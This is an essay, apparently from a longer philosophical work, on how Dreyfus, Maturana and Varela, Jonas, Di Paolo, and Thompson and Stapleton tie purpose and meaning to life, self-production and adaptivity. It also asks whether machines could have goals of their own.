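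Which pattern the bulb settles into depends on the rabbit's past experience with carrots as well as on the present smell. After the smell triggers this process, it plays no further part. The pattern itself gets the rabbit ready to eat, without the brain first building a description of a carrot and then inferring that carrots are for eating. If the rabbit can't get at the carrot properly, its brain may switch to another attractor, and the rabbit drags the carrot away instead. Success then changes how sensitive the bulb is to the smell. When the rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for all the others shift slightly too, unlike the entries in a computer's memory, which stay the same when a new one is added.

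Dreyfus valued Freeman's model because it shows how an animal could respond to what is relevant without searching through a store of facts. He suggested that people do something similar. When a classroom gets too warm, they notice the windows and ignore the chalk dust in the corners, because experience has changed how the room looks to them. He may be right, but a model of a rabbit's sense of smell is far from explaining how a handicapper reads the obituaries. Freeman didn't even claim to know in detail how the stronger connections give rise to an attractor.

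The model also assumes that the rabbit has needs. Hunger determines which connections become stronger, so the model can explain how the smell of carrots comes to matter to an animal that already needs food. It doesn't explain why the animal has any needs, which Jonas had tried to explain by metabolism.

Dreyfus comes somewhat closer to the argument from survival here than he had in 1972. He says in a note that he is leaving uniquely human meaning aside and writing about the significance that people share with animals. But he explains why people and animals bother to deal with their surroundings at all without saying that they would otherwise die. Borrowing from Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he says that people and animals are drawn to get a better grip on their situation, as someone in front of a house feels drawn to walk round and see the back.

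He had also softened his position on computers. In 1972 he had treated the machine's determinate states as an obstacle in principle. But Freeman had programmed his model, and Dreyfus accepted that a computer could represent the brain's moves from one attractor to another, because each move is a discrete event. He now thought the difficulty was the body. A model of the brain would find things significant as people do only if the programmers also modelled a human body, including "our needs, desires, pleasures, pains", and a person's cultural background and way of moving. He thought nobody had a chance of doing this in the real world.

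This sets a very high standard, but a machine must meet it only to find things significant the way people do and act intelligently in their world. A machine with a different body and different needs might find other things significant, as a rabbit does. This conclusion doesn't rule that out or require the machine to be alive.

### Haugeland on not giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland made a related complaint, that computers don't give a damn. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains that he meant a computer has no sense of itself that an experience could diminish or enlarge. People have one, which is why they can feel guilt, shame and embarrassment. Haugeland argued that some of what people say makes sense only to someone who can be affected in this way, so translating an embarrassing story requires understanding what is embarrassing about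 it.

A man might wave back at a stranger and then realise that she was waving at somebody behind him. He may wince at the memory for years, even though he lost nothing he needs to stay alive. A bacterium acts to stay alive but presumably can't be embarrassed, so acting to stay alive is not enough for caring in Haugeland's sense. Haugeland may still be right that computers don't care, but his own example shows at most that a translator must recognise embarrassment. A program might learn to do that from the way people write about embarrassment, without ever feeling it.

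### Needs built in or learned

The obvious reply to Dreyfus is that engineers could give a machine needs without specifying in advance what would satisfy them. The machine could have an internal quantity that rises when something goes wrong, and no information about how to lower it. It would try one thing after another until the quantity fell, and from then on it would seek out whatever had worked. This looks much like the restlessness, search and relief that Dreyfus describes. Ashby's homeostat did something similar when it changed its own connections until its magnets returned to the centre. Each of its switches was always in a definite position, but no part of the machine specified which position would work. So a machine can be in a determinate state without containing a description of what would satisfy it.

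Dreyfus would probably answer that the engineer still decided what counts as relief. Ashby chose the limit of about 45 degrees, and the homeostat could never discover that it had wanted something else. In the book, Dreyfus denies that people recognise what they need by checking it against an "objective, determinate criterion". What gratifies them can also change while they search, as it does for the man who falls in love.

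This account is plausible for love but much less so for thirst. A person may come to prefer tea to water, but the body needs water regardless, and physiologists can measure the shortage. Dreyfus himself says that his point is most obvious for the less instinctual needs, so his case against programming needs is strongest for the needs that have least to do with staying alive. The argument is hard to extend to bacteria, because a bacterium's need for sugar seems about as determinate as a need can be.

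A machine might also learn what its goals are. Botelho and colleagues wrote a program that moves toy blocks in a simulated world and observes its own behaviour. It works out which arrangement of blocks that behaviour seems to aim at, then explains each move by what it contributed. Like the man in love, it finds out what its goal was only after acting. But the goal it finds is a set of statements about where the blocks should be, and the observing part of the program can already detect when the task is over and whether it has succeeded. Dreyfus could fairly say that the program has discovered a goal that somebody else had set.

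Dreyfus was more cautious about a computer that would start out like a child. He granted that children begin with some fixed responses, since otherwise they could never start to learn, but said that they outgrow them. Whether a computer could do the same, he argued, depends on how far learning relies on indeterminate needs and on an ability to respond to a whole situation. He suspected that it relies on them heavily, but said that the question was beyond the psychology and computer techniques of his day.

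In a note to his 2007 article, Dreyfus wrote that Freeman's model needs an addition from reinforcement learning, a method by which a system learns from repeated rewards what to do and how much reward to expect. This is how the rabbit would learn to get hold of the carrot. Dreyfus didn't discuss where an artificial system's reward would come from. The rabbit's reward comes from eating when hungry, whereas a program's is usually a number that a programmer has defined. A defender of the argument from survival would say that only the rabbit's reward is its own, because only the rabbit can starve. Dreyfus didn't make that argument in the article, where he asked for a system with needs like those of human beings.

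## 1972 to 2002: autopoiesis, from a theory without purposes to a theory of purpose

Dreyfus left open why an animal has any needs at all. In 1972, the year Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela published a short book on what makes an organism alive. They called living things machines and denied that these machines have purposes. Thirty years later Varela used the same theory to argue that every organism has purposes of its own, and much of enactivism has followed his later view.

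### How a cell produces itself

Maturana taught biology to medical students, who kept asking him what all living things have had in common since life began. In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela 1980), which contains the 1972 book in English, he recalls that he could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but could not tell when the list was complete unless he already knew what a living thing was. Such lists also have trouble with cases like mules, which are clearly alive but can hardly ever reproduce.

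Maturana and Varela's answer was autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system, such as a living cell, is a network of processes that produces its own components. These components keep the network going and mark it off from its surroundings.

1. Food molecules enter the cell through its membrane, a thin and mostly fatty skin.
2. Enzymes inside the cell speed up reactions that turn the food into new parts, including more enzymes and more fatty molecules.
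3. The fatty molecules join the membrane and replace those it has lost.
4. The membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting off into the surrounding water, so the reactions can continue.

The reactions make the membrane, which keeps the chemicals together. If the cell bursts, the chemicals drift apart, the reactions stop and nothing makes a new membrane.

A car is different because its parts come from a factory, and driving it doesn't make more of them. A crystal doesn't qualify either, because its form depends on its parts staying in fixed positions, whereas a cell keeps its form while its parts are replaced.

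Maturana and Varela regarded autopoiesis as a special case of homeostasis, in which the thing that stays constant is the system's own organisation. A cell that loses its organisation is no longer a cell. An autopoietic system therefore regulates something it cannot lose without ceasing to exist, which Ashby's homeostat did not.

They also claimed that a physical system is alive if and only if it is organised in this way, whatever it is made of. A machine that produced itself would therefore count as alive. They dismissed as "nonsense" the fear that life would lose its awe if people could design it.

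The definition is harder to apply to anything larger than a cell. The cyberneticist Stafford Beer wrote in his preface to the book that firms, universities and countries also produce themselves and must therefore be alive. Maturana and Varela took no position on human societies. Their caution mattered more once Varela had tied purpose to self-production, because if Beer was right, universities would then have purposes separate from those of their staff and students.

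### The computer model of 1974

The theory first appeared in English in a journal article, *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974), after several leading journals had rejected an earlier manuscript. The article presented the definition together with a computer simulation of a very simple case. The simulation applies a few rules to a flat grid containing one catalyst and many particles of substrate, which serve as raw material.

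1. When two substrate particles lie next to the catalyst, they can fuse into a link. The catalyst stays as it was.
2. Neighbouring links can bond. Each link can bond with two others, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
3. Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and other links cannot.
4. A link can decay back into two substrate particles, whether or not it belongs to a chain.

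The catalyst makes links around itself, and in a successful run some of them close into a ring with the catalyst inside. Substrate still leaks in, so the catalyst goes on making links, which stay trapped inside the ring. Eventually a link in the ring decays and leaves a gap. If one of the spare links drifts into the gap and bonds with its neighbours, the ring is whole again. Without the catalyst there would be no new links, and the ring would decay for good.

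Varela and his colleagues wanted to illustrate their definition with a minimal case. The model shows how a boundary can last although every part of it is temporary. It also helps to explain why they saw no need for purposes. The model has no rules about gaps, mending or rings. A link that fills a gap has drifted about until it happened to lie beside a broken end, although an onlooker may say that it moved there in order to mend the ring.

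The model is an incomplete example of self-production because the network never makes its catalyst, which was there from the start, whereas a real cell makes its own enzymes. The links are also only entries in a computer's memory. Maturana and Varela equated life with autopoiesis in physical space, so the program would not count as alive even if it satisfied the definition in every other way.

In *Life and mind*, Evan Thompson (2004), who worked with Varela for many years, raises a deeper doubt. Each square of such a grid responds only to its neighbours, so the ring as a whole arguably exists only for the person watching the screen. He and Varela had argued that in a real cell, though, the whole constrains what its parts do. Thompson also discusses the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computer program can simulate how an organism produces, from within, every cause of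 its own production. If Rosen was right and his argument covers autopoiesis, as some of Varela's Chilean successors hold, the 1974 program cannot be a true case of it. But this would not prevent a chemist from making a self-producing system out of real molecules.

### Machines without purposes

Maturana and Varela used "machine" to mean any system whose behaviour follows from the relations between its parts, whether or not people built it. In their view, even the machines that people build contain no purposes. Saying that a corkscrew opens wine bottles helps a listener to picture it, but its parts would be the same, and related in the same way, if its owner only used it to hang up a coat.

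Maturana and Varela said the same of organisms. The state of a chick embryo one day, together with the warmth of the nest and other conditions, produces its state the next. An onlooker who has seen hens can think of the embryo and the hen together, and so describes the embryo as on its way to becoming a hen. The future hen does not cause this development. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had also denied that the future acts on the present, but they had kept the word "purpose" for behaviour that feedback corrects. Maturana and Varela held that purpose belongs only to the observer's description, and concluded that living systems "are purposeless systems".

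Maturana and Varela were arguing mainly against "teleonomy", the biologists' term for the apparent purposefulness of organisms. The French biologist Jacques Monod, for example, described organisms as carrying out a project, ultimately to pass on what is characteristic of their species. Maturana and Varela objected that this treats the individual as only a means to that end, and they concluded that nobody can use biology to justify sacrificing individuals for the good of the species or of society.

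Maturana had another reason for excluding purposes from the description of an organism. He wanted to describe it as autonomous, purely in terms of its own operation, and a purpose relates a thing to something beyond it, as a corkscrew's purpose relates it to bottles and drinkers. Yet Varela later found the organism's purposes in this same autonomy.

The argument is right about the definition of autopoiesis, which doesn't mention purposes and doesn't need to. But a definition can leave out something that follows from it. The definition of a triangle as a figure with three straight sides doesn't mention that its angles add up to 180 degrees, but they still do. Whether purposes follow from self-production is therefore a separate question.

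Maturana and Varela would say that causes fully explain what an organism does, which leaves nothing for a purpose to explain. But this argument applies to people as well. They mention themselves as organisms that "may even appear capable" of setting a purpose in advance. If a complete causal explanation excludes purposes, they had no purpose in writing their book. If people can have purposes even though causes explain everything they do, then a bacterium's being a machine doesn't show that it has none.

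### What sugar means to a bacterium

By 1991 Varela was writing about what an organism's surroundings mean to it. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela 2002) quotes a passage from his 1991 paper that distinguishes an organism's environment from its world. The environment is the physical surroundings and their effects, while the world is those same surroundings as they affect whether the organism can keep itself going. Sucrose is part of the environment of both a stone and a bacterium, but it is food only in the bacterium's world. Varela called this added meaning a "surplus of signification".

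Oxygen is another example. People die within minutes without it, but it kills many of the bacteria in their gut. A chemist who knew everything about the oxygen molecule but nothing about organisms could not say whether it was good or bad for anything.

But an organism can't make up its world as it likes. Sucrose feeds the bacterium only because it dissolves, spreads through water and can cross a membrane. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* had described the organism almost entirely from within. In that description, outside events only set off changes that the organism's own structure determined. According to *Feeling the signs*, a 2002 essay, this approach risked solipsism, the view that nothing exists outside oneself, and Varela's later work tried to avoid solipsism.

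Varela was not yet willing to speak of purposes, either in 1991 or in a paper of 1997 that he had written for a conference five years earlier. Thompson describes how he pressed him on this by email in June 1999. Varela was by then committed to phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and Thompson thought that this fitted badly with his old denial of purpose. Varela answered that he was "still quite suspicious" of purpose. He preferred to speak of the organism's "sense-making", its ability to make some things in its surroundings significant. By December he had changed his mind and wrote that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology". (Teleology is the explanation of things by their purposes.)

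Thompson objected that sense-making already seems to involve purpose. Whether it does depends on how one reads the passage about sucrose. If the passage means only that sucrose keeps the bacterium's metabolism going, much as rain keeps a river flowing, then no purpose is involved, but nothing is good or bad for the bacterium either. If it means that sucrose is good for the bacterium, then the bacterium must be trying to do something, or at least have some standard of its own by which it does well or badly. Varela's position of the early 1990s drew its interest from the second reading but relied on the first to deny purpose.

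### Kant's natural purposes

Varela and Andreas Weber, a scholar in Berlin, looked for a solution in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* of 1790. Kant distinguished being useful to something else from having an internal purpose. Rivers are useful to sailors, but he thought this did not justify saying that rivers exist for the sake of shipping. The parts of an organism, however, exist for one another. In Kant's example, a tree's trunk and branches produce the leaves, and the leaves keep the trunk and branches alive. He called such a thing a "natural purpose" and described it as "both cause and effect of itself".

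The parts of a watch also exist for one another, in that each wheel has its place in the whole. But one wheel doesn't make another, and a watch doesn't replace a missing wheel. For Kant, a natural purpose must organise itself. Weber and Varela see this as an almost literal anticipation of autopoiesis. The resemblance is close, since Kant's description of a tree also fits the cell, with a membrane and its enzymes in place of the leaves and the trunk.

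Kant thought that people have to judge an organism as if someone had made it for a purpose, although they may not conclude that anyone did. He did not claim to know that organisms have purposes. In his view, people explain a thing mechanically by showing how its parts produce the whole, but in an organism the whole also seems to be responsible for its parts. The familiar way for that to happen is through a plan, as an architect has an idea of the whole house before it is built. Kant thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone.

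Kant believed that human beings, because of the kind of minds they have, would never be able to study organisms without the idea of purpose. He also declined to say that organisms are really just mechanisms. Weber and Varela reject the way many biologists read "as if", which is that talk of purpose is a convenience they can drop once they find the causes. Kant and the young Varela both placed purpose in the person who judges, but they disagreed about whether biology could manage without it.

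### How Weber and Varela dropped the "as if"

*Life after Kant* appeared in 2002, the year after Varela died. In it, Weber and Varela argue that purposes belong to organisms themselves, and they use the theory of autopoiesis and Jonas's philosophy to remove Kant's restriction.

Autopoiesis addresses Kant's puzzle about parts and wholes by explaining how a membrane and the reactions inside it can sustain each other without a plan. Nobody has to imagine a planner, even as a manner of speaking. This is a real advance on what was known in 1790, but it doesn't establish that organisms have purposes. Someone could equally conclude that biologists now understand the causes and can stop talking about purposes, which is what Maturana and Varela had said in 1972.

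Weber and Varela therefore need Jonas to answer Kant, who had treated purpose as an idea that people bring to the things they study. Following Jonas, they argue that people are living beings before they are scientists and first know purpose from their own wish to go on existing, so when people see bacteria swim away from a harmful chemical, they can understand from their own case what the bacteria are doing. Kant had supposed that only a mind very different from the human one could grasp directly how an organism works, but Weber and Varela suggest that people already have this kind of insight just by having living bodies.

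They then combine the two lines of thought. A cell that produces itself is an individual, and it has a point of view because things can help or hinder its self-production. In their words, self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". They find two purposes in every organism, which are to maintain its own identity and, in doing so, to give significance to its surroundings. They add, with Jonas, that an organism aims at more than lasting as long as possible, since a rock lasts longer. It matters to the organism that its particular form of life continues.

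"Inevitably" here amounts to the sufficiency claim, that whatever must act to stay in existence thereby has goals of its own. The only support for this claim, beyond the definition of autopoiesis, is what people know from being alive. Weber and Varela also write that "a world without organisms would be a world without meaning". This goes further, because it implies that only organisms could be a source of meaning, and they don't argue for it.

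### Whether the theory projects human experience

If people recognise purpose in bacteria because they know it in themselves, they may only be projecting it. Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, object that Jonas credits all organisms with a concern for their own preservation and a desire for what is good for them. They consider this anthropomorphism and warn that it puts enactivism at odds with the cognitive science it hopes to reform. People do make such mistakes, as when some owners name their robot vacuum and feel sorry for it when it gets stuck.

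Hverven and Netland (2021) give the fullest reply in *Projection or encounter?*, drawing on works by Jonas that enactivists seldom read. They point out that scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a matter of method. This doesn't show that there are no purposes, just as searching a beach with a metal detector can't show that there is no wood in the sand. The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks science has disproved purpose, but, as Hverven and Netland recognise, it gives no positive reason to believe in purpose.

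They also find in Jonas the argument that nobody can consistently deny that anything has purposes, because a person who argues for the denial is trying to convince someone. This shows at most that people have purposes. Jonas extended the conclusion to other organisms by appealing to evolution. Humans descend from simpler creatures by small steps, so it would be strange if purpose had appeared suddenly with humans. But purpose could have evolved gradually, long after the first cells, as eyes did. Evolution makes it likely that chimpanzees have purposes, but it doesn't settle whether bacteria do.

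Hverven and Netland's most original argument is that people encounter life in other creatures and don't have to project it onto them. In *Organism and Freedom*, a manuscript that publishers rejected in his lifetime, Jonas describes finding a lizard by the roadside and tickling it with a stalk of grass to see whether it is alive. Similarly, someone who has planted a sapling watches for some days to see whether it grows. In a 1969 essay, Jonas held that people come to know their own minds only through their dealings with others. He denied that they first find purposes in themselves and then attribute them to other creatures, as the charge of projection assumes. He also thought that animals recognise aggression in other animals, even those of a different species, from their eyes or posture.

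This is plausible for lizards, since a person who sees one dart away from a hawk hardly needs to consult her own feelings to take it to be escaping. But the tickling test distinguishes a living lizard from a dead one, and the question is whether all living things have purposes. A vacuum robot also moves when someone nudges it. Hverven and Netland accept that a first impression can mislead, and say that closer study usually exposes the mistake. Closer study of the robot would reveal a motor and no metabolism, but that would rule out purpose only for someone who already believes that purpose requires metabolism. People also don't encounter bacteria directly, as they do lizards, and Jonas's remarks about expressive behaviour are about animals.

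Hverven and Netland acknowledge weaknesses in their case. Soon after the passage about the lizard, Jonas writes that people witness sensation only in themselves, which is close to the view Hverven and Netland are trying to free him from. They think Weber and Varela invite the charge of projection by starting from a person's own wish to exist. They also criticise Jonas for treating other organisms as human beings with something taken away. An eagle's flight, for instance, is a freedom that people don't have, but his scheme can count it only as a way of moving around.

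Enactivists made other replies in commentaries on Villalobos and Ward's article. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* maintains that enactivism does justify its claims about purpose scientifically. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* holds that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous. It can mean getting an idea from human experience, or wrongly applying that idea to things that are not human. People may well have learned what weight is by lifting things, but a stone at the bottom of the sea is still heavy. So the human origin of the idea of purpose is no objection to applying it to bacteria. However, anyone can weigh a stone on a scale without relying on what it feels like to lift it, and Weber and Varela offer no comparable test for purpose.

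Their own account makes the comparison with people more difficult. They say that a multicellular animal is not autopoietic in the way a single cell is, and that its autonomy comes through its nervous system. But the wish to go on living that people know from experience is also that of an animal with a nervous system, so people may learn very little from it about what self-production involves in a creature without one.

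Feeling raises a similar difficulty. Weber and Varela ascribe a "subjective perspective" to the simplest organisms, and some biologists and philosophers even call bacteria conscious. Thompson doesn't go that far. His view is easier to believe, and it makes the charge of projection less serious. But people know their own purposes largely by feeling them. If bacteria don't feel, they still behave in ways that keep them alive, but a biologist can observe this without any inside knowledge.

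### What the change of mind rested on

*Life after Kant* does not mention that Varela had once held the opposite view, so his reasons for changing his mind are partly conjecture. Thompson points to his immersion in phenomenology and his closer study of biologists whom Kant had influenced. He adds, more tentatively, that Varela was ill for years, had a liver transplant and underwent chemotherapy, and so experienced in his own body what it is for life to be at stake. This may well be part of the explanation, though illness can lead a person to see his own struggle everywhere as well as to notice something true about life.

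Thompson also tries to reconcile the two views. He says Maturana and Varela were right in 1972 that purpose forms no part of autopoietic organisation, and Varela was right in 2002 that purpose arises when an actual organism deals with its surroundings, just as one can describe a key's exact shape without mentioning the lock it fits. This removes the contradiction about the definition but not the whole disagreement, because Maturana and Varela had considered how organisms relate to their surroundings and had assigned any purpose in that relation to the observer. Thompson needs the relation to be purposive whether or not anyone describes it. Both sides accept that sucrose feeds bacteria whether or not anyone observes it, so that fact alone doesn't settle the disagreement.

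Varela came to see purpose in autopoiesis by reinterpreting the theory, not through any discovery about cells. The definition was much the same in 2002 as in 1972, but he now held that a thing which produces itself has a stake in continuing to do so. Reinterpreting known facts is legitimate, and the later view has the advantage of allowing that people, including those who hold it, have purposes. But one can reject it without making any mistake about biology.

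Later work in chemistry also counts against the claim that purpose follows from self-production. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, describes tiny artificial bubbles that make more of their own membrane and can close a tear in it. They are autopoietic in a minimal sense, but they have no metabolism and can't adjust to changes around them as bacteria do. They would be alive by the 1972 standard and have purposes by the 2002 one. Thompson accepts neither conclusion. He holds that an organism must also have what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the capacity to register whether its condition is getting better or worse and to respond. Autopoiesis alone doesn't provide this, since a slowly starving bacterium still produces itself and so fits the definition as well as a well-fed one does.

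## 2005 to 2009: adaptivity, and Thompson and Stapleton on sense-making

Self-production sets a standard for whether a bacterium exists, but not for how well it is doing. Yet sugar is supposed to be good for the bacterium, and more sugar better than less. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo proposed adaptivity to fill this gap. Thompson and Stapleton then made adaptivity part of the account that Botelho and colleagues cite for the argument from survival.

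### Registering better and worse

A cell can survive some changes, perhaps a few degrees of warming or an hour without food, but not others. The range of changes it can survive may also shift over time. A cell that withstands a change is robust, even if it does nothing in response.

Froese and Ziemke quote Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. This regulation has two results when the system, such as a cell, comes close enough to the limit of what it can survive.

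1. The system distinguishes tendencies that carry it towards the limit from tendencies that carry it away, and acts on the difference.
2. It turns tendencies of the first kind into the second kind, or at least brings them closer to it, so that it doesn't arrive at the limit still moving outwards.

Two hypothetical cells each start with 60 units of energy, lose 2 units a minute, and die if they fall below 20. The first cell carries on as before, repairing its membrane almost until it dies. It has 40 units after ten minutes and 20 after twenty, and dies a moment later. The second cell registers at 40 units that its energy is falling. It stops growing, which cuts the loss to 1 unit a minute, and swims off. Ten minutes later, with 30 units left, it reaches food and its energy begins to rise.

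The direction of change matters in this definition as well as the level. A third cell might have 40 units and be gaining energy because it has just found food. It has as much energy as the second cell had when it changed course, but it doesn't need to change course. Likewise, a cell whose energy fell to exactly 20 units and stopped there would survive.

"Registers" need not mean that the cell notices or feels anything. Froese and Ziemke explain that an adaptive system can monitor its own effort, so it doesn't need separate information about the outside world. If a cell has to draw on its reserves faster and faster to stay as it is, the rising effort can trigger the change of course.

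The first cell needs food as much as the second does, but nothing in it turns the need into action. It is like the sailor who needs vitamin C but doesn't crave lemons. Adaptivity improves on the 2002 theory by supplying the missing step between a need and a motive.

It is less clear that adaptivity also supplies the standard of better and worse. Having 25 units is arguably worse for the first cell than having 55, even though the cell doesn't register the difference, just as scurvy is bad for a sailor who has never heard of it. The standard would then come from the cell's need to keep going, and adaptivity would only be a way of responding to that standard. Di Paolo similarly holds that self-production is enough to give an organism a purpose, and that adaptivity lets it evaluate what it needs for that purpose and find more ways to get it.

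Adaptivity alone can't explain why a system has goals of its own, because a vacuum robot also detects that its battery is running low and drives to its charging station. If a flat battery counted as the limit of what the robot can survive, the robot would be adaptive. Di Paolo needs a limit at which the system itself stops existing, so he also needs an account of which kinds of system can stop existing in the relevant way.

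### Closure and precariousness

Thompson and Stapleton give such an account at the start of their article, which mainly compares enactivism with the extended mind thesis. That thesis holds that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. The standard example is Otto, a forgetful man who relies on his notebook as other people rely on memory. Thompson and Stapleton barely mention machines.

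Thompson and Stapleton start from the question of what makes a system autonomous. They set three conditions on the processes that make it up.

1. The processes depend on one another, both to arise and to continue as a network.
2. Together they make the system a single unit in whatever domain they belong to, such as chemistry in the case of a cell.
3. They determine how the system can interact with the world.

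A cell's reactions and membrane make each other possible, form one bounded thing, and determine what the cell can take in and respond to.

The first condition leads to operational closure, which means that every process in the system depends on at least one other process in the same system. Thompson and Stapleton stress that a physical system of this kind must still be open to energy and matter, since a cell that took nothing in would soon run down.

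Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, a later handbook chapter, turn closure into something a scientist can test for.

1. She chooses some processes to observe and interferes with each of them in turn.
2. Sometimes interfering with one process only alters another. If she turns a thermostat down, the room gets cooler but something still regulates its temperature. She draws no arrow.
3. Sometimes the second process stops altogether, as temperature regulation does when she unplugs the air conditioning. She then draws an arrow from the first process to the second.
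4. She looks for a group in which every process has an arrow from another member of the group and an arrow to another member. Such a group is operationally closed.

A plant needs sunlight, so an arrow runs from the sun to photosynthesis. No arrow runs back, because the sun would shine without plants, so the sun is not part of the closed group.

A scientist's interests affect what she finds. If she never looks at a cell's membrane, she will miss the loop between the membrane and the reactions inside it. But her interests don't create the loop, and other scientists can check that it exists. This partly answers the objection that an organism is a unit only in an observer's description, but it doesn't show that anything is good or bad for the organism.

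Closure alone is also too easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, computer grids whose squares change according to the state of their neighbours. When such a grid stops changing, each square keeps its state because its neighbours keep theirs, so the squares form a closed network.

In *The Embodied Mind*, the 1991 book that introduced enactivism, Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch used a cellular automaton called Bittorio to show how a system picks out what is significant in its surroundings, in this case random ones and zeros. *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism* (Kee 2018) reports that they called this a minimal kind of interpretation, though they admitted that it was far from the kinds that depend on experience. Bittorio falls short of the later enactivist standard because it lacks something that every cell has.

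It lacks precariousness. A process in a closed network is precarious if it would stop without support from the rest of the network, whatever outside support remained. Suppose a ventilator took over a patient's breathing as soon as her body could no longer sustain it. Her breathing would not be precarious, because it could continue without the rest of the network.

Di Paolo and Thompson define autonomy as closure together with precariousness. Each process in an autonomous system tends to run down, and the system lasts only because the other processes continually prevent this, using energy and matter from outside. This is the most careful version of the idea that a living being has to act to keep existing. In this version, the need to act comes from every part of the organism, as well as from occasional dangers such as hunger or predators.

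Precariousness also gives enactivists a reason to doubt that a computer program could be autonomous. A programmer can easily simulate the two cells above by making a number fall by 2 at every step. But the number falls only because the program is written that way, and the computer stores a 20 as securely as a 60. Di Paolo and Thompson argue that precariousness is the inability of the parts to last without the whole, not a function that some part performs. On their view, a simulation can approximate precariousness but not have it.

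This is a good argument against treating a simulated death as a real one, but it applies much less to physical machines, which can fall apart. Di Paolo and Thompson suggest that a full model of autonomy may have to be a material system. The imagined robot of fast-corroding metal seems to pass their test, because it must keep painting itself to hold its frame together and needs an intact frame to paint. They could exclude the robot by requiring an autonomous system to generate its parts as well as sustain them, but they would then face the same difficulty as Jonas.

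### Sense-making and emotion

Thompson and Stapleton accept Di Paolo's point that self-production alone is not enough for sense-making. They require adaptive autonomy, which in a bacterium consists of self-production and adaptivity. They hold that these two together are sufficient for sense-making. In animals with nervous systems, adaptive autonomy takes more complex forms that involve perception and movement.

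Thompson and Stapleton argue from autonomy to meaning. An autonomous system keeps itself going under precarious conditions. Some of its interactions with the world help it do so and others hinder it, so there is a point of view from which interactions count as good or bad. If the system is also adaptive, it regulates its behaviour accordingly, and so makes sense of its surroundings by responding to what they mean for its own continuation.

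Their example is the bacterium in the sugar gradient. With self-production alone, a bacterium could at most distinguish enough sugar from too little, but an adaptive bacterium can treat more sugar as better. Thompson and Stapleton don't insist on calling this cognition and are happy for others to call it "proto-cognitive".

The step from helping and hindering to a point of view is the most open to doubt. Rust hinders a bridge from standing, but nobody infers that the bridge has a point of view. An enactivist can answer that a bacterium produces itself and responds to what hinders it, while a bridge does neither. That difference is relevant, but a critic could accept every fact about how the bacterium regulates itself and still say that "point of view" is only a vivid description of those facts.

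Some enactivists share part of this doubt. Kee proposes reserving the term "sense-making" for creatures that feel. Staying alive would then no longer be enough for meaning, because bacteria presumably feel nothing. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that simple organisms create meanings at all, although they accept that such organisms are directed towards things in their surroundings. In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review of their book, Froese (2014) replies that they describe organisms as driven by interests without explaining what makes something an interest. He is right that they need to explain this, and adaptive autonomy is a candidate explanation, though not the only one.

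Thompson and Stapleton also connect sense-making with emotion. What has value for a system attracts or repels it, and they regard these tendencies to approach or avoid as the basis of emotion. They see abstract problem solving as a narrow kind of cognition that depends on this broader, more emotional kind. When a woman hears footsteps behind her on a dark street, her fear is part of how she takes them to be dangerous, not a reaction that comes after she has worked out that they might be.

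They support this with research on the brain, including a 2008 review by the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa. He found that brain regions once thought to serve emotion also take part in cognition, and vice versa, and that complex behaviour depends on networks that are neither purely emotional nor purely cognitive. This is good evidence that emotion and cognition are hard to separate in people and other animals with brains. It doesn't show that a bacterium's attraction to sugar is a simple form of emotion, or that nothing could think without emotion. Still, linking the two brings Thompson and Stapleton close to the first premise of the argument from survival, that meaning requires motives, since they describe cognition as involving "motivated action tendencies".

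### What Thompson and Stapleton claimed

Botelho and colleagues attribute the argument from survival to Thompson and Stapleton. This is fairer than attributing it to Dreyfus, but it still goes too far.

Thompson and Stapleton make a version of the necessity claim. They write that "without autonomy (operational closure) there is no original meaning", only derivative meaning that an outside observer attributes. Because their definition of autonomy includes precarious conditions, this implies that a system must keep itself in existence for things to have original meaning for it. Their version is more demanding than the necessity claim, since the system must also consist of processes that generate and sustain one another.

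Thompson and Stapleton's one brief reason is that sense-making has no reference point unless the system is an adaptive, self-sustaining unit. But the robot librarian's reference point could be the order of its shelves, and they don't argue that this must belong to its designer instead. They say at the outset that they "do not intend to offer detailed arguments" for enactivism, and that they want to show how it differs from the extended mind thesis. Since they only meant to set out the claim, it would be unfair to blame them for not proving it, and wrong to cite the article as proof.

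Thompson and Stapleton don't claim that only living beings can have goals and meaning of their own. They call living organisms the "paradigm" cognitive beings, which leaves room for others, and they say that autonomy could in principle be realised in ways other than autopoiesis. Their candidates include nervous systems, immune systems, insect colonies and human social groups. All of these depend on living cells, but Thompson and Stapleton don't say that every autonomous system must contain cells, and a machine with adaptive autonomy would apparently meet their requirements.

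Thompson and Stapleton's main example, the bacterium, also doesn't support the claim that only living beings can have goals and meaning of their own. Even if everything they say about it is true, it supports only the sufficiency claim, qualified to include adaptivity. The conclusion that Botelho and colleagues report also requires showing that meaning has no other source and that no lifeless thing has to keep itself in existence.

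### Froese and Ziemke on imposed goals

A better way to support the necessity claim is to find something that behaves purposefully without having to maintain itself, and show that its goals are not its own. Froese and Ziemke attempt this with robots. They take one example from Bourgine and Stewart, who had proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit, but left open where the limit comes from. Bourgine and Stewart imagined a robot that moves around on a table and must neither stand still nor fall off. By their definition, the robot is cognitive as long as it does this, although it doesn't produce itself.

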